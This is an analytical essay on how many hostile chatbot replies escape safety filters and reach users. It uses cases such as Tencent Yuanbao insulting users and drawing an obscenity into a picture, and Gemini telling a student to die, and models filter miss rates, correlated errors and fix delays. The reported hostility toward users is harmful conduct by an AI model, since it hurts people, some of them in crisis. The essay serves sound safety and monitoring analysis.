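In a statement about the first Yuanbao insults, which Zhitongcaijing (2026) carried on 5 January, Tencent said it had begun internal investigations and optimisations "to try to prevent similar situations from happening again". About six weeks later, the man in Xi'an received his New Year picture. Tencent then said it had made corrections, according to Wallstreetcn. Tencent did not say in either statement what it had changed.

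The January work may have failed, or it may have fixed a different problem. The earlier insults were text in a coding session, and the later one was lettering in a picture, which a retrained text filter could have missed. A separate image model may have produced the insult, or the language model may have written it and passed it on to be drawn.

The two cases may also share a cause. TechNode describes the January users as trying to modify code, and the man in Xi'an had asked for several changes to his picture. Tencent blamed multi-turn interactions for the second case. If repeated requests for changes make Yuanbao more likely to turn abusive, the January work did not address that cause or did not reduce it enough.

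The timing is only weak evidence. Suppose Yuanbao's insults had been making the news once every six weeks. If the January work changed nothing, the chance of at least one more case in the next six weeks was 63%, compared with about 10% if it had cut the rate tenfold. The second case therefore counts against a large improvement, but one earlier case is hardly enough to estimate a rate, and journalists had more reason to report a second case after January.

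Tencent had the logs, so it could have rerun the January conversation and variants in which a user keeps asking for changes to an essay, a table or a picture. If both failures had the same cause, running those variants might have revealed the second failure before New Year's Eve.

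## How many harmful replies still reach users

Some hostile replies get past every filter and reach a user before anyone can apply a fix. If each of these is an escape, the expected number is

escapes per day = replies per day × generation rate × false-negative rate.

The first two factors give the number of hostile replies the assistant writes, and the third is the share the filter misses. The results below are for an assistant that sends 1 billion replies a day.

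| Generation rate | Hostile replies written per day | Escapes if the filter misses 50% | Escapes if it misses 10% | Escapes if it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

If harmful replies reach users independently of one another, at an average of λ a day, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^(−λ). At least one is practically certain in the first two rows, and the chances in the last row are 99.3%, 63% and 9.5%.

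An average of one harmful reply a day still leaves more than a third of days with none. In a footnote to their paper, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and put the chance of at least one harmful answer at approximately 1. The average number of harmful answers is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Harmful replies that reach users may not be independent, since Yuanbao insulted one user twice within two hours. Suppose they average one a day but come in bursts of five, all to the same person. A burst begins every five days on average, and the chance of one on a given day falls to 18%. The table still gives the right number of replies, but only a fifth as many people receive them.

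The formula also shows how good a filter would have to be. At a billion replies a day and a generation rate of one in a million, the assistant writes 365,000 hostile replies a year. To average fewer than one escape a year, the filter's false-negative rate has to be below

1 / 365,000 ≈ 2.7 in a million.

A filter exactly that good would still have a 63% chance of letting at least one hostile reply through in a given year. For a 95% chance of a year with none, it could miss only about one hostile reply in 7 million. The best guard model in the tests by Waibl and colleagues missed 4.2% of harmful replies, roughly 15,000 times the miss rate that gives the 63% chance. If the filter still missed 10%, the generation rate would have to fall to about one in 36 billion to give that same 63% chance.

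### How many replies assistants send

OpenAI's latest total for daily ChatGPT prompts appears to be more than a year old. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about the same figure for mid-2025, based on an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. By August 2025, the daily total had passed 3 billion, and nearly 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*.

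The number of weekly users has since grown to 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. In August 2025, weekly users sent an average of about 4.3 messages a day. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 5.1 billion messages a day.

ChatGPT users may well send more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If the average user's activity had risen that much since August 2025, the total would be 7.7 billion messages a day. But hundreds of millions of people have joined since then, and newcomers send fewer messages, so 5 billion a day is a reasonable working figure. Each message normally gets one reply, so ChatGPT would have about five times as many escapes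 as the table shows.

For other assistants, companies mostly publish user counts. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, says that Google counted a billion monthly users of the Gemini app in August 2026 and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. It warns against comparing these monthly figures with ChatGPT's weekly one. If Gemini's monthly users averaged one message a day, which is a guess, Gemini would send a billion replies a day, as in the table.

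### Two ways to halve the total

Because the formula multiplies the generation rate by the false-negative rate, halving either one halves the number of hostile replies that reach users. If the model writes 1,000 hostile replies a day and the filter misses 10% of them, 100 reach users. That number falls to 50 if the model writes only 500 or if the filter misses only 5%.

The side effects differ, however. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold enough to halve the misses also flagged another 500,000 harmless replies a day. Making the model write fewer hostile replies doesn't add false alarms, though retraining can change its behaviour in other ways.

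The two are equivalent only if changing one factor doesn't affect the other, and retraining may change both. A model's training and its filter may both work best against blatant abuse. In this invented example, retraining halves the number of hostile replies, but all the replies it prevents are blatant.

| | Written before | Share the filter misses | Escapes before | Written after | Escapes after |
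|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Subtle | 200 | 40% | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 500 | 87.5 |

The number of hostile replies that reach users falls by only an eighth. The filter hasn't changed, but its overall miss rate rises from 10% to 17.5% because a larger share of the remaining hostile replies are subtle. A company that measured its filter's miss rate before retraining the chatbot would therefore have to measure it again afterwards.

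### Why a second filter catches less than expected

Suppose a company adds a second filter that also misses 10% of hostile replies, and blocks a reply if either filter flags it. It is tempting to multiply 10% by 10% and expect 1% to get through. That is correct only if the second filter does as well on the replies the first one missed as it does on hostile replies in general. The correct calculation is

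share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Share both miss | Escapes out of 1,000 hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

To find out which row applies, the company has to run the second filter on hostile replies that the first one missed, because the filters' separate miss rates are not enough to tell. Such replies are hard to find.

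The two filters can miss the same replies even if they have nothing in common, because some replies are hard for both. Before retraining, the filter in the example missed 2.5% of blatant replies and 40% of subtle ones. Suppose the second filter has the same miss rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's within each kind of reply. Together they would miss, on average, 0.5 of the 800 blatant replies and 32 of the 200 subtle ones. The total of 32.5 is more than three times the 10 expected from multiplying the filters' overall miss rates. A third such filter would reduce the total to about 13, compared with 1 if the overall rates were multiplied.

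There may be some hostile replies that none of the filters can detect. Filters that read only text would miss the obscenity that Yuanbao drew in a New Year picture, for example. If 10 of the 1,000 hostile replies were of that kind, at least 10 would reach users however many text filters the company added.

Safeguards that work differently can miss far fewer of the same cases. In the Ash audit, the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources in only 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, or about 4%. But both safeguards detected distress in the user's messages, and the chatbot can't be relied on as a second check when its own replies are hostile.

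A cascade of two classifiers blocks a reply only if both flag it. If each misses 10% of hostile replies and their errors are independent, the cascade blocks only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and misses 19%. If both classifiers miss exactly the same replies, the cascade misses only 10%. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the number of misses in a cascade, although they increase it when either filter can block a reply on its own.

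### Replies that arrive before the fix

Output filters can keep a hostile reply off the screen. User reports, log reviews and public complaints come after somebody has received it, so they can't reduce that day's escapes. They help by shortening the time until the company fixes the cause. For a failure that a fix can end,

total escapes = escapes per day × days until the fix.

Withdrawing a reply after showing it prevents an escape only if the user hasn't yet read the hostile part.

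The time until a fix includes the wait for someone to report the problem and the time staff need to solve it. If users report 1% of hostile replies, an average of 100 people receive one by the time the first report arrives, including the person who reports it. If the failure is rarer, the first report takes longer to arrive, but the average is still 100 people. The table assumes that staff recognise the first report as genuine and then take three days to fix the problem.

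| Escapes per day | Average wait for the first report | Escapes during the wait | Escapes during the three-day fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| 100 | 1 day | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 14 minutes | 100 | 30,000 | 30,100 |

For the rarest failure, nearly all the hostile replies that reach users do so before anyone at the company knows about the problem. A faster response from engineers would help very little, but if users reported 5% of hostile replies instead of 1%, the number reaching users would drop from 103 to 23. For the most common failure, the same improvement in reporting would spare only 80 of 30,100 people, while rolling back in one day instead of three would spare 20,000.

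In practice, fixes have taken from hours to weeks. Grok's faulty update was live for 16 hours. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o about five days after the rollout started, and Yuanbao's second insult came about six weeks after Tencent had announced its "optimisation". At 100 escapes a day, there would be about 67, 500 and 4,200 escapes over these periods.

When hostile replies have many unrelated causes, each too rare to notice, fixing one cause lowers the total only slightly. If 100 of these replies got past the filters each day, users would receive 36,500 a year.

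### A range from OpenAI's measured rates

So far the generation rate has been invented. The closest real figure is GPT-5.4's harassment rate in production, 63.4 per 100,000 replies, from the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues. Using it requires several assumptions:

- The rate applies to all of an assistant's replies, including those in the kinds of traffic that the study left out.
- The grader labelled the replies correctly.
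- A certain share of the harassment is hostility towards the user that nobody asked for. The study doesn't report this share, so the table tries 10%, 1% and 0.1%.
- The rate describes replies either before or after filtering.

If the production sample excluded blocked replies, the 63.4 already includes only replies that got through, so multiplying it by the filter's false-negative rate would account for the filter twice. With a filter that misses 10% of harmful replies, the result would be ten times too low.

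At a billion replies a day, the harassment rate corresponds to 634,000 replies. The number of escapes per day would be:

| Share of harassment that is unprovoked hostility | Rate already reflects filtering | Rate before filtering, filter misses 50% | Rate before filtering, filter misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63,400 | 31,700 | 6,340 |
| 1% | 6,340 | 3,170 | 634 |
| 0.1% | 634 | 317 | 63 |

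For every billion replies, between 63 and 63,400 harmful ones would still reach users. At ChatGPT's estimated volume of 5 billion replies a day, that would be roughly 320 to 320,000 harmful replies a day.

Some hostile replies may count as hate or self-harm instead of harassment. Adding the rates for those two categories to the harassment rate gives at most 106 per 100,000, which would raise every number in the table by about two-thirds. Grader errors could change the numbers more. If the grader wrongly flagged 50 harmless replies in every 100,000, only about a fifth of the 63.4 flagged per 100,000 would be real harassment.

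The share that is unprovoked is still by far the biggest uncertainty. The shares in the table differ by a factor of 100, whereas the harassment rate varied by a factor of about two across the four GPT-5 models.

The top of the range is hard to believe. If 320,000 harmful replies reached users each day and only one recipient in 10,000 posted a screenshot, about 32 new posts would appear every day. With 320 harmful replies a day, there would be about one post a month, which looks more like the handful of cases that have become widely known. This is weak evidence, because the posting rate is a guess. If only one recipient in a million posted, the top of the range would produce about one post every three days.

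The bottom row corresponds to about 0.6 unprovoked hostile replies per million, close to the rate of one in a million used in many of the examples. The match doesn't confirm that rate, because the 0.1% is also a guess.

OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by having people read the roughly 444 replies behind the 63.4 figure. If none of them were unprovoked hostility, the upper limit would be 3 in 700,000 by the rule of three, or about 4.3 per million. That would rule out the first two rows of the table, as long as the grader had not missed many hostile replies.

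### What "isolated" and "low-probability" can mean

Tencent called the first Yuanbao insults a "low-probability anomaly", but with tens of millions of daily users, a low probability could mean a hundred hostile replies a day or thousands. Suppose Yuanbao sends 100 million replies a day. It would write 100 hostile replies a day if one in a million were hostile, and 10,000 if the rate were one in 10,000, which most people would also call low.

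Google's claim of an "isolated incident" is stronger, and may mean that nobody else received such a reply. Suppose Gemini was also sending 100 million replies a day in 2024. For a 95% chance that no hostile reply reached a user in a whole year, at most about one reply in 700 billion could be hostile and get past the filters.

But at a rate that low, the chance of even one case in a year would have been only 5%. The student's case is therefore evidence that the rate was higher, and at a higher rate he was probably not the only one. This argument assumes a steady rate. If the reply came from a temporary fault that Google fixed, his could have been the only case.

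The full phrase was "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", and the second half doesn't imply the first. Angell and colleagues use a formula that helps here. If F is the share of conversations whose elicitation probability is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n conversations exceeds that level is

1 − Fⁿ.

Suppose only one conversation in a billion is as risky as the student's. If an assistant handles 100 million a day, the chance of another equally risky one is about 10% on any given day, and there would be about 37 in a year. These conversations might have nothing to do with homework or old age, and an engineer who looked at only one could sincerely describe the failure as specific to that conversation.

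Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by estimating the elicitation probability of each of their 7,725 reworded requests. The estimates for 30% of the requests reliably predicted how risky the worst of the other 70% would be. Google could in principle make a similar estimate from its logs, but ordinary conversations vary much more than the researchers' two groups, which came from the same set of harmful requests.

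"Isolated" may simply mean that Google knew of no other case. That could well have been true, but if users report only 1% of hostile replies, one known case could mean that about a hundred others went unreported.

### Whether a count is the right measure

These counts may make assistants sound more dangerous than they are. Even rare failures become frequent over enough replies, so a heavily used assistant will send users more harmful replies than a less used one that is just as safe.

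The risk to each user is small. At 4.3 messages a day, the average ChatGPT user receives about 1,560 replies a year. If the model generates one harmful reply in a million and the filter misses 10% of them, one reply in 10 million is an escape, and the user has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of receiving one in a year. But with 1.2 billion users, that is nearly 190,000 escapes a year.

The assistant also compares well with people. A customer-service agent who writes 50 replies a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years will write 440,000 replies. At the assistant's rate of one escape in 10 million, the agent would insult an innocent customer about once in 23 careers, and few people would do so that rarely. However, an agent who told a customer to die would probably lose the job, while a model that does so keeps answering other users.

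Counts also don't measure severity. Telling a programmer with a broken sticker feature to "get lost" counts the same as telling someone to die, though most people would shrug off the first or laugh about it.

However, severity can also make the problem look worse. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 is in a crisis when the hostile reply arrives, and that it does 10,000 times as much harm to that person as to anyone else. Those few people then suffer

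(0.001 × 10,000) / (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 91%

of all the harm. Both numbers are invented, but they show why an average can mislead. The student's sister made a similar point when she said that he was lucky to have her support.

A risk of 1 in 6,400 per user is also an average, and some users may face a much higher risk than others. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, rewording one harmful request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, an increase of about 300 million times. Nobody has shown that the risk varies as much for harmless questions. If it does, some people's usual way of writing could put them at far greater risk than the average user. If messages written in distress were among the riskier ones, the people most likely to receive a hostile reply would also be those it hurts most.

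The objection is right about comparisons. A company that wants to know whether its new model is safer than the old one or a competitor's should use rates. But the rate doesn't show how many people have been hurt, and the company needs that number to decide how much to spend on prevention.

A count broken down by severity would best inform that decision. Suppose 100 harmful replies reach users each day, of which 5 urge the user to die and 95 are merely rude. A fix that stopped 50 of the rude replies would halve the total. A fix that stopped the 5 that urge death would reduce the total by only 5% but would probably prevent far more harm.
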